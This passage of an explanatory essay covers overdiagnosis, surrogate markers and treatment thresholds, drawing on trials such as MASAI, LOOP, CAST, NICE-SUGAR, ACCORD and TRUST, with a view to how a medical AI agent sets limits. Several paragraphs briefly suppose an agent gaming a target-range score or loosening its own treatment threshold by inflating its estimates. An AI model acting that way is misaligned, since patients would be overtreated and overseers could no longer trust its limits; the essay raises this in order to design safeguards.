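AI makes it easier to search for more abnormalities. In a 2019 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and Welch argued that machine learning could make overdiagnosis worse. Developers train a model on images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer". Adamson told Cancerworld that this is a problem because pathology has no gold standard for the diagnosis. Pathologists disagree about early lesions, and their labels describe how the tissue looks, but the patient needs to know how the lesion will behave. A model could match every label and still be unable to separate dangerous cancers from harmless ones.

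Adamson and Welch suggest training models to recognise an intermediate category. They argue that when pathologists disagree about whether a lesion is cancer, the patient has reason to be more optimistic. The extra category would at least stop a model from presenting a disputed case as a clear one, but it wouldn't supply the missing standard. For that, developers would need to know how each lesion behaved without treatment, and doctors treat nearly all of them.

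In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the Swedish MASAI trial, to their knowledge the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. They randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI, and the number of false positives was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

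| Cancers found at screening | With AI | Standard reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Invasive, grade I (least aggressive) | 100 | 67 | +33 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | +10 |
| Invasive, grade III (most aggressive) | 35 | 29 | +6 |
| DCIS, low grade | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DCIS, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 | +9 |
| DCIS, high grade | 32 | 20 | +12 |

(Six of the 76 extra cancers fall outside the graded rows.)

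Hernström and colleagues rightly stress that they found no increase in low-grade DCIS, which would have added to overdiagnosis, and that they found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 compared with 6). But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, and overdiagnosis is most plausible for slow-growing tumours like these.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. They cover interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The results showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38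 compared with 48.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, and 11 fewer surfaced afterwards. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. The other 65 or so might have turned up at a later screening round or might never have mattered, and the trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

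Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But overdiagnosed cancers also count as caught. If AI had found 76 harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Moynihan, Henry and Moons made the general complaint years earlier in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (2014), writing that researchers usually assess whether a test detects a disease, but seldom whether it detects the disease at a stage that matters.

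*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the small invasive cancers found in MASAI as a sign of real benefit. The panel may be right, but as Sánchez points out, none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

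In MASAI, radiologists also decided which women to recall, a safeguard that an autonomous agent might lack. The AI flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled only 39% of them. An agent that ordered follow-up for every flag would have produced many more false positives than the trial did.

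### Screening for an irregular heartbeat

The same problem arises outside cancer. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and anticoagulants (blood thinners) lower the risk. Many people have brief episodes without noticing. Finding and treating these episodes seems like an obvious way to prevent strokes.

The Danish LOOP trial tested this in people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke, such as diabetes or high blood pressure. Researchers implanted a recorder in 1,501 people to monitor their heart rhythm continuously, while 4,503 had usual care. Doctors recommended an anticoagulant if the recorder detected atrial fibrillation lasting at least six minutes. The American College of Cardiology's *LOOP* (2021) reports that monitoring tripled both the detection of atrial fibrillation and the number of people who started anticoagulants.

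The benefit was much less impressive. The American Heart Association's *LOOP Study Data Summary Slide* reports stroke or systemic embolism (a clot blocking an artery elsewhere in the body) in 4.5% of people with monitoring and 5.6% without, a difference that could be chance (hazard ratio 0.80, p = 0.11). Death rates were nearly identical, at 11.2% and 11.3%. Major bleeding, the main danger of anticoagulants, occurred in 4.3% with monitoring and 3.5% without, according to HCPLive, a difference that could also be chance. Taken at face value, these rates mean that monitoring 1,000 people would prevent 11 strokes or embolisms and cause 8 major bleeds. LOOP doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives little support to treating everyone whose recorder finds something.

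In an editorial quoted by Healio (2021), Ben Freedman and Nicole Lowres explained the trial's result by suggesting that the short episodes implanted recorders detect may not carry the same stroke risk as the atrial fibrillation doctors find in ordinary practice. Jesper Svendsen, who led LOOP, and his colleagues concluded that "not all screen-detected atrial fibrillation should merit anticoagulation" (quoted in Physician's Weekly). The recorders correctly detected an abnormal rhythm, but it was doubtful that six minutes of it called for the same drug as the established condition.

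Watches and phones extend this kind of monitoring to far more people. *Evidence Gaps and Lessons in the Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Martín-Luján, 2025) describes 149 high-risk patients aged 65 to 85 who used a heart rhythm app for two weeks. The app flagged 18 of them, and doctors confirmed 13 new cases of atrial fibrillation during follow-up. The study also identified gaps in the guidance on when to give such patients anticoagulants, so doctors can find the condition without being sure how to treat it.

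Smartwatches detect fewer episodes of atrial fibrillation than implants do. In the Find-AF 2 Watch trial of patients who had recently had a stroke, the watches' sensitivity depended on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch (Uhe, 2026, *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*). If Freedman and Lowres are right, missing short episodes may not matter much in healthy users.

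UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announces a randomised trial of whether a home blood pressure monitor that also detects atrial fibrillation shortens the time to diagnosis. A positive result would be useful, but earlier diagnosis only adds lead time unless it also leads to fewer strokes.

### The normal range as a trigger

A rule that lets an agent act only when a finding is outside the normal range would stop it from treating people whose results are all normal. The rule would still have permitted nearly all of the overdiagnosis in South Korea, because even a very small thyroid cancer is abnormal tissue. It would also have permitted anticoagulants for every six-minute episode in LOOP.

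The rule also applies too late, because an agent can only compare a result with a range after the test, and by then the cascade may have begun. Limiting which tests the agent orders would do more, for example by requiring a symptom or a screening programme with good trial evidence before a scan. For abnormalities that are found anyway, the decision to treat needs to depend on whether treatment helps. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* notes that South Korean practice is to monitor most thyroid cancers smaller than half a centimetre. An agent that followed this principle would leave many abnormal findings untreated, although it would treat more of them if a committee widened the definition of what needs treatment.

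Limiting an agent to abnormal results can also prevent a search that would have helped. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI model rated as high risk. Researchers randomly assigned them to an additional MRI scan or no scan, and over 27 months counted every cancer that appeared between screenings, had reached the lymph nodes, or was invasive and larger than 15 mm. The rate of these cancers was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without. This measure doesn't count overdiagnosis, so the MRI group may have had some. But an agent that acted only on abnormal mammograms would not have offered any of these women the scan.

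## Does bringing a number back to normal help the patient?

Using a normal range as an agent's target relies on the assumption that patients do better once their results move into the range. Most of those results are surrogate markers, which stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as survival or having enough energy. Surrogates are convenient because they can change within days, while a difference in deaths may take years to appear. To test whether moving a surrogate helps, researchers randomly assign similar patients to two targets, or to a drug and a placebo, and compare the outcomes patients care about. Aiming for normal results led to fewer deaths in some of these trials and more in others.

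### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. Its patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Of the 755 patients who then took encainide or flecainide, 63 died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for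 every 21 patients treated.

Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so an agent watching for side effects would have had no warning. The researchers couldn't explain the deaths at the time. The usual explanation now is that these drugs slow electrical signals through the heart, which can start a fatal rhythm in muscle that is scarred or short of blood. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second trial, which tested another drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

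A finding of harm also applies to a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied CAST's findings to heart conditions the trial never studied, and may be withholding a useful drug as a result.

### Red blood cells in dialysis patients

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red cell production, so most people on dialysis are anaemic. Doctors can give them a manufactured version called epoetin. They usually measure anaemia by haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, or by haemoglobin, which rises and falls with it. Patients with higher values tend to live longer.

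In *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values*, Besarab and colleagues (1998) randomised 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease to a normal haematocrit of 42% or a low one of 30%. In the normal group, 202 of 618 patients died or had a heart attack, compared with 164 of 615 in the low group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. The risk ratio was 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9, which made the difference look as if it could easily be chance.

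Daniel Coyne, a US kidney specialist, later obtained the report that the drug's maker had filed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, Coyne (2012) found that the published interval was far wider than the ordinary 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.56. The 1998 paper had also linked higher haematocrit to better physical function, but in the filed report, patients assigned to the higher target had no such improvement (p = 0.88).

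Mortality fell as haematocrit rose *within* each group, even though the group with the higher target did worse. Healthier patients respond better to epoetin, so they reach higher haematocrits, and they also live longer. An agent that learned from either group's records alone would have concluded that it should raise haematocrit.

Nobody has established why the higher target did harm. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) considers large doses of epoetin and intravenous iron as possible causes, but finds that the analyses conflict. The CHOIR and CREATE trials tested higher targets in patients who were not yet on dialysis. In CHOIR, heart attacks, strokes and deaths were more common with a haemoglobin target of 13.5 g/dL than with a lower one. CREATE found no cardiovascular benefit from a target in the normal range (*Erythropoietin Action in Stress Response, Tissue Maintenance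 and Metabolism* summarises both).

Raising haemoglobin partway to normal looks safer than raising it all the way. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used the records of 8,628 UK patients to imitate a randomised trial of darbepoetin, a similar drug. Compared with a haemoglobin target of 9.5 to 11.5 g/dL, the estimated death rate was 8% lower with a target of 10.5 to 12.5 and 20% higher with a target of 12.5 to 14.5. Either difference could be due to chance, but the pattern fits the earlier trials.

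### Glucose in intensive care

Severe illness raises blood glucose, and intensive care patients with high glucose die more often. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at one hospital. Holding their glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL, roughly the normal range, reduced deaths. Professional societies soon recommended this target, and many hospitals adopted it.

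The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial contradicted that result (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*). The trial randomised 6,104 patients to a glucose target of either 81 to 108 mg/dL or 180 mg/dL or less, and a computer algorithm guided insulin doses in both groups. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients with the near-normal target had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) affected 6.8% of the patients with the near-normal target and 0.5% of the others.

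Hypoglycaemia is the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, but Finfer and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the additional insulin or of lower glucose in general. Patients in the trial who had severe hypoglycaemia without being given insulin also died much more often, so very low glucose may partly be a sign that a patient is already dying.

Newer evidence makes it less certain that tight control causes extra deaths. Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, repeated the comparison in 9,230 patients, using a better dosing algorithm and no early intravenous feeding. Severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both groups (1.0% with tight control and 0.7% without), and death rates were similar, at 10.5% and 10.1%. Tight control seemed to reduce severe kidney injury, but patients did not leave intensive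 care sooner. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults*, pooled the records of about 14,000 patients from 20 trials. They found no difference in hospital deaths, but more than three times the risk of severe hypoglycaemia with tight control.

So a good algorithm can probably hold glucose near normal without killing anyone. It still gives most patients no benefit that they would notice.

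### HbA1c in type 2 diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes and a high HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over recent months, have more heart attacks. The ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), tested whether bringing HbA1c down to normal would prevent them. It randomised 10,251 people at high cardiovascular risk to a target below 6.0% (intensive) or 7.0 to 7.9% (standard). The intensive group reached a median of 6.4%, and the standard group 7.5%. After 3.5 years on average, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the researchers ended the intensive treatment. Slightly fewer people in the intensive group had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes (352, compared with 371), but this difference could be chance.

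The cause of the extra deaths is still disputed. According to *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, 10.5% of the intensive group needed medical help for hypoglycaemia, compared with 3.5% of the standard group. But an analysis of the trial's records found that neither severe hypoglycaemia nor any single drug accounted for the extra deaths. Another analysis found the excess mainly among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. If that is right, the patients in most danger were those whose doctors kept adding treatment without getting close to the target. An agent with a fixed target would also keep adding treatment unless it had a rule for when to stop.

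The long-term results are milder. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports no lasting difference in deaths from all causes, though cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more common in the intensive group.

Strict control has done better in people with newly diagnosed diabetes. In the British UKPDS trial of such patients, it reduced damage to small blood vessels, the kind that leads to blindness and kidney failure, according to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*. The choice of drug also mattered. *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* reports that overweight patients who took metformin to lower their glucose had 36% lower mortality than those on conventional treatment.

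### The tired 75-year-old again

The woman in the earlier example has a TSH of 5.2, and an agent with the normal range as its target would give her levothyroxine until her TSH fell below 4.0. The TRUST trial, reported in *Thyroid hormone therapy for older adults with subclinical hypothyroidism* (Stott, Rodondi and colleagues, 2017), tested almost the same policy in similar patients. It randomised 737 people aged 65 or over to levothyroxine or placebo. Their average age was 74, their median TSH was about 5.7 and their thyroxine was within range. A computer adjusted each dose, without a doctor's involvement, to bring TSH between 0.40 and 4.59.

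After a year, average TSH was 3.63 with levothyroxine and 5.48 with placebo, so the computer lowered TSH as intended. Tiredness did not improve. On a 0-to-100 scale, the groups differed by 0.4 points in favour of placebo, with a confidence interval from 2.1 in favour of the drug to 2.9 against it. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 9 points.

Even the 132 participants with the most symptoms did no better on the drug, according to a later analysis summarised in NHS's *L-Thyroxine Therapy for Older Adults With Subclinical Hypothyroidism and Hypothyroid Symptoms*. Many of the others had few symptoms to begin with, and so had little room to improve. Ebell, in a summary for family doctors, notes a slight improvement in tiredness among those followed for two years, but considers it marginal. The trial was also too small to settle whether levothyroxine prevents heart disease.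 Ao, Noordam and colleagues (2026) found no effect on blood markers of heart and metabolic risk, except for possible improvements in the 27 participants who started with a TSH of 10 or more.

Her TSH may also return to normal on its own. Stott and colleagues screened 2,647 older people who had already had a raised TSH, and in 1,645 of them (62%) it had fallen below 4.60 without treatment. An agent should therefore repeat her test after a few months before deciding whether to treat her. Otherwise she might spend the rest of her life taking a drug she didn't need.

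### Trials in which normal, or lower, was better

Agents should sometimes act on abnormal numbers. In three well-known trials, patients benefited greatly from treatment that moved a marker towards normal or well past the level at which doctors usually stopped.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Levels reached | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCCT (1993) | 1,441 people aged 13 to 39 with type 1 diabetes | Near-normal glucose or conventional care | HbA1c of about 7% or 9% | 76% lower risk of developing diabetic eye disease |
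| JUPITER (2008) | 17,802 people with LDL cholesterol below 130 mg/dL | A statin or placebo | LDL of about 55 or 110 mg/dL | 142 or 251 major cardiovascular events |
| SPRINT (2015) | 9,361 people aged 50 or over at raised cardiovascular risk, without diabetes | Systolic blood pressure below 120 or below 140 mmHg | About 121 or 136 mmHg | 155 or 210 deaths |

In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), the benefits of intensive treatment lasted for decades, and the patients who received it later had fewer heart attacks and strokes. They also had about three times as much severe hypoglycaemia during the trial, a danger that automated insulin delivery has since reduced. But the DCCT doesn't show that a normal HbA1c is the best target, because fewer than 5% of the intensive group kept their average in the normal range. The intensive group's HbA1c of 7% was not far below the 7.5%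 of ACCORD's standard group, so the two trials conflict less than they seem to.

SPRINT is better evidence for going beyond a customary limit, because the usual target at the time was 140. Several guideline committees later lowered their targets. Aiming for 120 also caused more fainting and acute kidney injury, though not enough to cancel the benefit. An agent copying SPRINT would need to measure blood pressure the same way. Staff used automatic devices after a period of rest, often with nobody else in the room, which tends to give lower readings than a hurried clinic visit. An agent that aimed for 120 on clinic readings would therefore treat patients more intensively than SPRINT did.

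The ACCORD trial had tested the same two targets in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes and found no clear reduction in cardiovascular events. The Chinese BPROAD trial (2024) then compared them in 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes and found 21% fewer major cardiovascular events with the lower target. ACCORD was probably too small to show a clear benefit, though for some years diabetes had seemed a possible explanation for its different result.

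JUPITER's participants had ordinary levels of LDL, the form of cholesterol that builds up in artery walls, but all of them had raised C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. The researchers also stopped the trial early, which tends to exaggerate a benefit, and more people developed diabetes on the statin than on placebo. HOPE-3 (2016) removed the first of these doubts by finding a benefit in people who were not selected by cholesterol or C-reactive protein. Among its 12,705 participants, who were at intermediate risk of cardiovascular disease, 3.7% of those on a statin died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 4.8% on placebo.

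### Why the results differ

A simple equation helps to separate the explanations. If a treatment changes a marker by ΔM, its total effect on the patient is

total effect = b × ΔM + D

where b is the benefit that each unit of change in the marker causes, and D is everything else the treatment does. An agent that watches only the marker sees ΔM and nothing else in the equation.

b can be zero, or close to it, if the marker isn't on the causal path to the outcome. LDL is clearly on that path for heart attacks. People who inherit low LDL have fewer of them, and several kinds of drug that lower LDL also prevent them. In the statin trials, each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) reduction in LDL cut major vascular events by about a fifth, almost regardless of patients' starting level. Haematocrit in dialysis patients is different, because it partly reflects how healthy they already are. HbA1c seems to fall in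 between. It matters for small blood vessels, but *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?* pooled randomised trials and concluded that it isn't a valid surrogate for death.

A treatment can move a marker the right way and still do serious harm through its other effects. The clearest case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), where the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but caused fatal heart rhythms. These other effects can also differ between patients with the same HbA1c if one reached it with metformin and the other with several drugs and a lot of insulin.

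Sometimes b is negative because the abnormal value is an adaptation. Some researchers think that raised glucose in severe illness helps to supply the brain and immune system. If so, lowering it should do harm even without hypoglycaemia. Gunst and colleagues found no sign of such harm, so the strong version of this idea is probably wrong for most patients. The question is more open for TSH in old age. *Within-Person Variation in Serum Thyrotropin Concentrations* describes a continuing debate over whether doctors should normalise TSH in older people or raise the upper limit of the range. The TRUST results support raising the limit, at least for mild elevations.

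Finally, the last stretch to normal usually takes the most treatment. In NICE-SUGAR, the near-normal group received about 50 units of insulin a day and had an average glucose of 115 mg/dL, while the other group received only about 17 units and averaged 144. Each step toward normal also often brings less benefit than the one before. In the DCCT, every 10% relative reduction in HbA1c cut the risk that eye disease would worsen by roughly 40%. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients would get worse at an HbA1c of 10%. Lowering it to 9% spares four of them. The fourth such step, from 7.3% to 6.6%, spares about one, while the risk of hypoglycaemia keeps rising. At some point the next step does more harm than good, and there is no particular reason to expect that point to be at the edge of the normal range.

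### When the measure becomes the target

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy in the 1970s. Before epoetin, a high haematocrit was a sign that a dialysis patient was relatively well. Once doctors adjusted everyone's dose to reach the same haematocrit, a sicker patient and a healthier one could have the same number and differ in how much epoetin they needed to reach it.

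In *NephMadness 2016*, Coyne (2016) recalls a 2004 study by Zhang and colleagues that linked higher epoetin doses to a higher risk of death. The drug's makers replied that sicker patients need more epoetin. Coyne answered that the same reasoning would explain away the apparent benefit of a high haemoglobin. Average haemoglobin in US dialysis patients had risen markedly, but their death rate hadn't fallen.

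Money made the haemoglobin target harder to abandon. Coyne, who had given paid talks for the manufacturers and later sued one of them, reports that the dialysis chain DaVita got 25% of its income from epoetin in 2005. The following year, a guideline committee raised the target one day before CHOIR results presented at the same conference showed harm. The committee went back to a lower target in 2007, and in 2011 a change in how the US government pays for dialysis removed the profit from prescribing more epoetin.

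Glucose control in intensive care followed a similar pattern. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how one trial in surgical patients led a US programme to adopt strict glucose control as a measure of hospital quality, and how hospitals then extended it to non-surgical patients. This happened before the NICE-SUGAR trial. A developer who scores an agent by the share of patients in range would repeat this mistake, and the agent would find ways to raise the score faster than a hospital would.

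Some targets remain useful despite Goodhart's law. In SPRINT, patients treated to a systolic pressure target below 120 mm Hg lived longer, because lowering blood pressure prevents strokes and heart failure. But Goodhart's law is a good reason for an agent to record the dose needed to hold a number steady. A patient who needs more and more of a drug to maintain the same normal value may be getting worse.

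### Would a ceiling at normal have helped?

Using the normal range only as a limit rather than a target, so that an agent could never push a patient past normal, would have prevented little of the harm in these trials. The dialysis patients' target was a normal haematocrit. Average glucose in NICE-SUGAR's intensive group was 115 mg/dL, still slightly above its target range, and ACCORD's intensive group never reached a normal median HbA1c. The limit would have ruled out the episodes of hypoglycaemia, which has some value, but it would still have allowed the treatment itself.

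The same limit would have blocked treatment that worked. Laboratories commonly label LDL below 100 mg/dL as optimal. The typical participant in the JUPITER trial started at 108 and reached 55 on the statin, so an agent that had to stop at 100 would have achieved about 15% of that reduction.

A normal range is therefore a safe target or a reliable limit on treatment only if trials have measured patient outcomes for that marker and that treatment in similar people. Suppose the tired 75-year-old also has heart disease and a systolic pressure of 145, but no diabetes or past stroke. SPRINT included more than 2,600 people aged 75 or over, and they benefited at least as much as the younger participants. An agent would have good evidence for lowering her blood pressure well below 140, if she tolerates the drugs, but almost none for lowering her TSH to 4.0.

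## Who sets treatment thresholds, and can they hold an agent back?

Even when trials show that lowering a number helps, an agent still needs a treatment threshold, which is meant to mark the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. In 1975, US physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the standard formula for this threshold, for doctors who have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis.

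### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. B is how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated, and H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if treated. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it helps on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the rule:

treat if p > H / (B + H)

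Suppose a breathless woman may have a blood clot in her lung, and the hospital's scanner is broken. An anticoagulant saves 20 of every 100 patients who have a clot, after subtracting deaths from bleeding, and kills 1 of every 100 who don't. With these assumed figures, the treatment threshold is a 4.8% chance of a clot, or 1 / (20 + 1). If 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance, treating them all saves 20 and kills 9. If the chance is 3%, treatment saves 6 and kills nearly 10.

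The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Doctors often follow the same logic without calculating the ratio. For example, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, but they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test. This produces two thresholds, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains for general practitioners. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. In between, the doctor tests and acts on the result. If the test detects a share Se of the people with the disease, correctly clears a share Sp of those without it, and does harm T to everyone who has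 it, then:

lower threshold = ((1 − Sp) × H + T) / ((1 − Sp) × H + Se × B)

upper threshold = (Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B)

Suppose the scanner is working again. It detects 90% of clots and correctly clears 95% of patients who don't have one, but the dye causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 2,000 (a deliberately high figure). The lower threshold is then about 0.6% and the upper one about 31%.

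If the scan were perfectly safe, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.3%. Below that, even a positive scan would leave the probability of a clot under 4.8%, so no result could justify treatment. An agent with this rule would have a reason to skip some risk-free tests. Unlike a reference range, this rule applies before the test is done.

### Thresholds for preventive drugs

Many drugs are for people who aren't ill yet, and the formula needs adjusting for them. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the original version can count the same thing twice when the "disease" is the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a second clot. Their solution is to treat the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the risk of the event:

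risk threshold = V × harm of treatment / relative risk reduction

V is how bad the patient considers the harm of treatment compared with the event. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an example in which V is 1, so the two are equally bad. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. It is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. For a patient who considered the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack, the threshold for this more effective drug would be 10%.

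### Net benefit

The same reasoning can test whether a prediction model is worth using. Vickers and colleagues use the example of men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. A doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit uses this ratio to put both on one scale:

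net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

Here n is the number of patients and pt is the threshold. The final fraction is simply H / B.

In their hypothetical study, 10 of every 100 men have a dangerous cancer, and an extra test detects 40% of these cancers and clears 90% of the other men. Using the test to select men for biopsy finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone finds all 10 cancers but leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. The table gives the net benefit per 100 men, with doing no biopsies scored as 0.

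| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies that equal one missed cancer | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy only after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 4 | −12.5 | 1.8 |

A decision curve plots these scores over a range of thresholds. Men who are very worried about cancer do better with an immediate biopsy, and most others do better with the test first.

Net benefit also detects a fault that common accuracy scores miss. If a model's risk estimates were all ten times too low, it would still rank patients in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk would get an estimate of 4% and would probably decline the biopsy. An agent whose estimates were too high would overtreat people, even with an excellent ranking score.

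### A better limit with weak inputs

A treatment threshold is a more principled limit than a reference range because it accounts for benefit, harm and what the patient cares about. The TRUST trial found that levothyroxine did not improve tiredness in patients similar to the tired 75-year-old with a TSH of 5.2. If the benefit, B, is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no amount of certainty about her thyroid would justify giving her the drug for tiredness.

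B and H are hard to estimate. In the clot example, a benefit of 5 to 30 lives per 100 and a harm of 0.5 to 2 would put the threshold anywhere from 1.6% to 29%. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that nobody can know either figure for an individual, so doctors have to rely on averages from trials. Some harms are also hard to quantify. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, who is considering having both breasts removed as a precaution.

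An agent that estimated these inputs itself could loosen its own limit, since doubling its estimate of the anticoagulant's benefit would cut the threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%. It could also get past a correct threshold by overestimating p. People outside the agent could sensibly set B and H from trial data, while the patient supplies V and the agent estimates only p. Developers can check p more easily than the other values, by comparing the agent's predictions with later diagnoses.

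### Who sits on the committees

Committees of specialists set most thresholds, and they have tended to lower them. *The creation of the health consumer* reports that new definitions in the 1990s raised the number of potential US cases by 14% for diabetes, 35% for hypertension and 86% for high cholesterol.

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined the most recent US panels to change the definitions of 14 common conditions. Of 16 publications, ten widened a definition, one narrowed it and five had an unclear effect. Some panels created a category of "pre-disease", some lowered a cut-off, and others adopted tests that diagnose people earlier. Six of the 15 panels briefly mentioned possible harms, but none assessed them rigorously, so they changed the threshold without a proper estimate of H in the formula.

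Among the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug or device companies, and the typical member with ties had them to seven companies. Three makers of blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 members of the panel that created "pre-hypertension" in 2003.

Moynihan and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from these figures that the ties caused the widening. They had no comparison group of panels without ties, and the one panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, had ties among 15 of its 17 members. Even without ties, specialists may favour wider definitions because they regularly treat patients whose disease was caught too late.

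### The 130 threshold for blood pressure

Blood pressure is the best-documented case of a changing treatment threshold, and the threshold hasn't always moved down. Doctors write blood pressure as two numbers, the pressure during a heartbeat (systolic) over the pressure between beats (diastolic). In *AAFP Publishes Practice Guideline With Blood Pressure Targets for Adults With Hypertension*, Lin (2022) recounts how the US government handed its guideline work to two heart organisations, the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA), in 2013. The outgoing committee still published its own guideline, which raised the treatment threshold for most older adults from 140/90 to 150/90. The main association of US family doctors declined to join the new panel because it was concerned about conflicts of interest.

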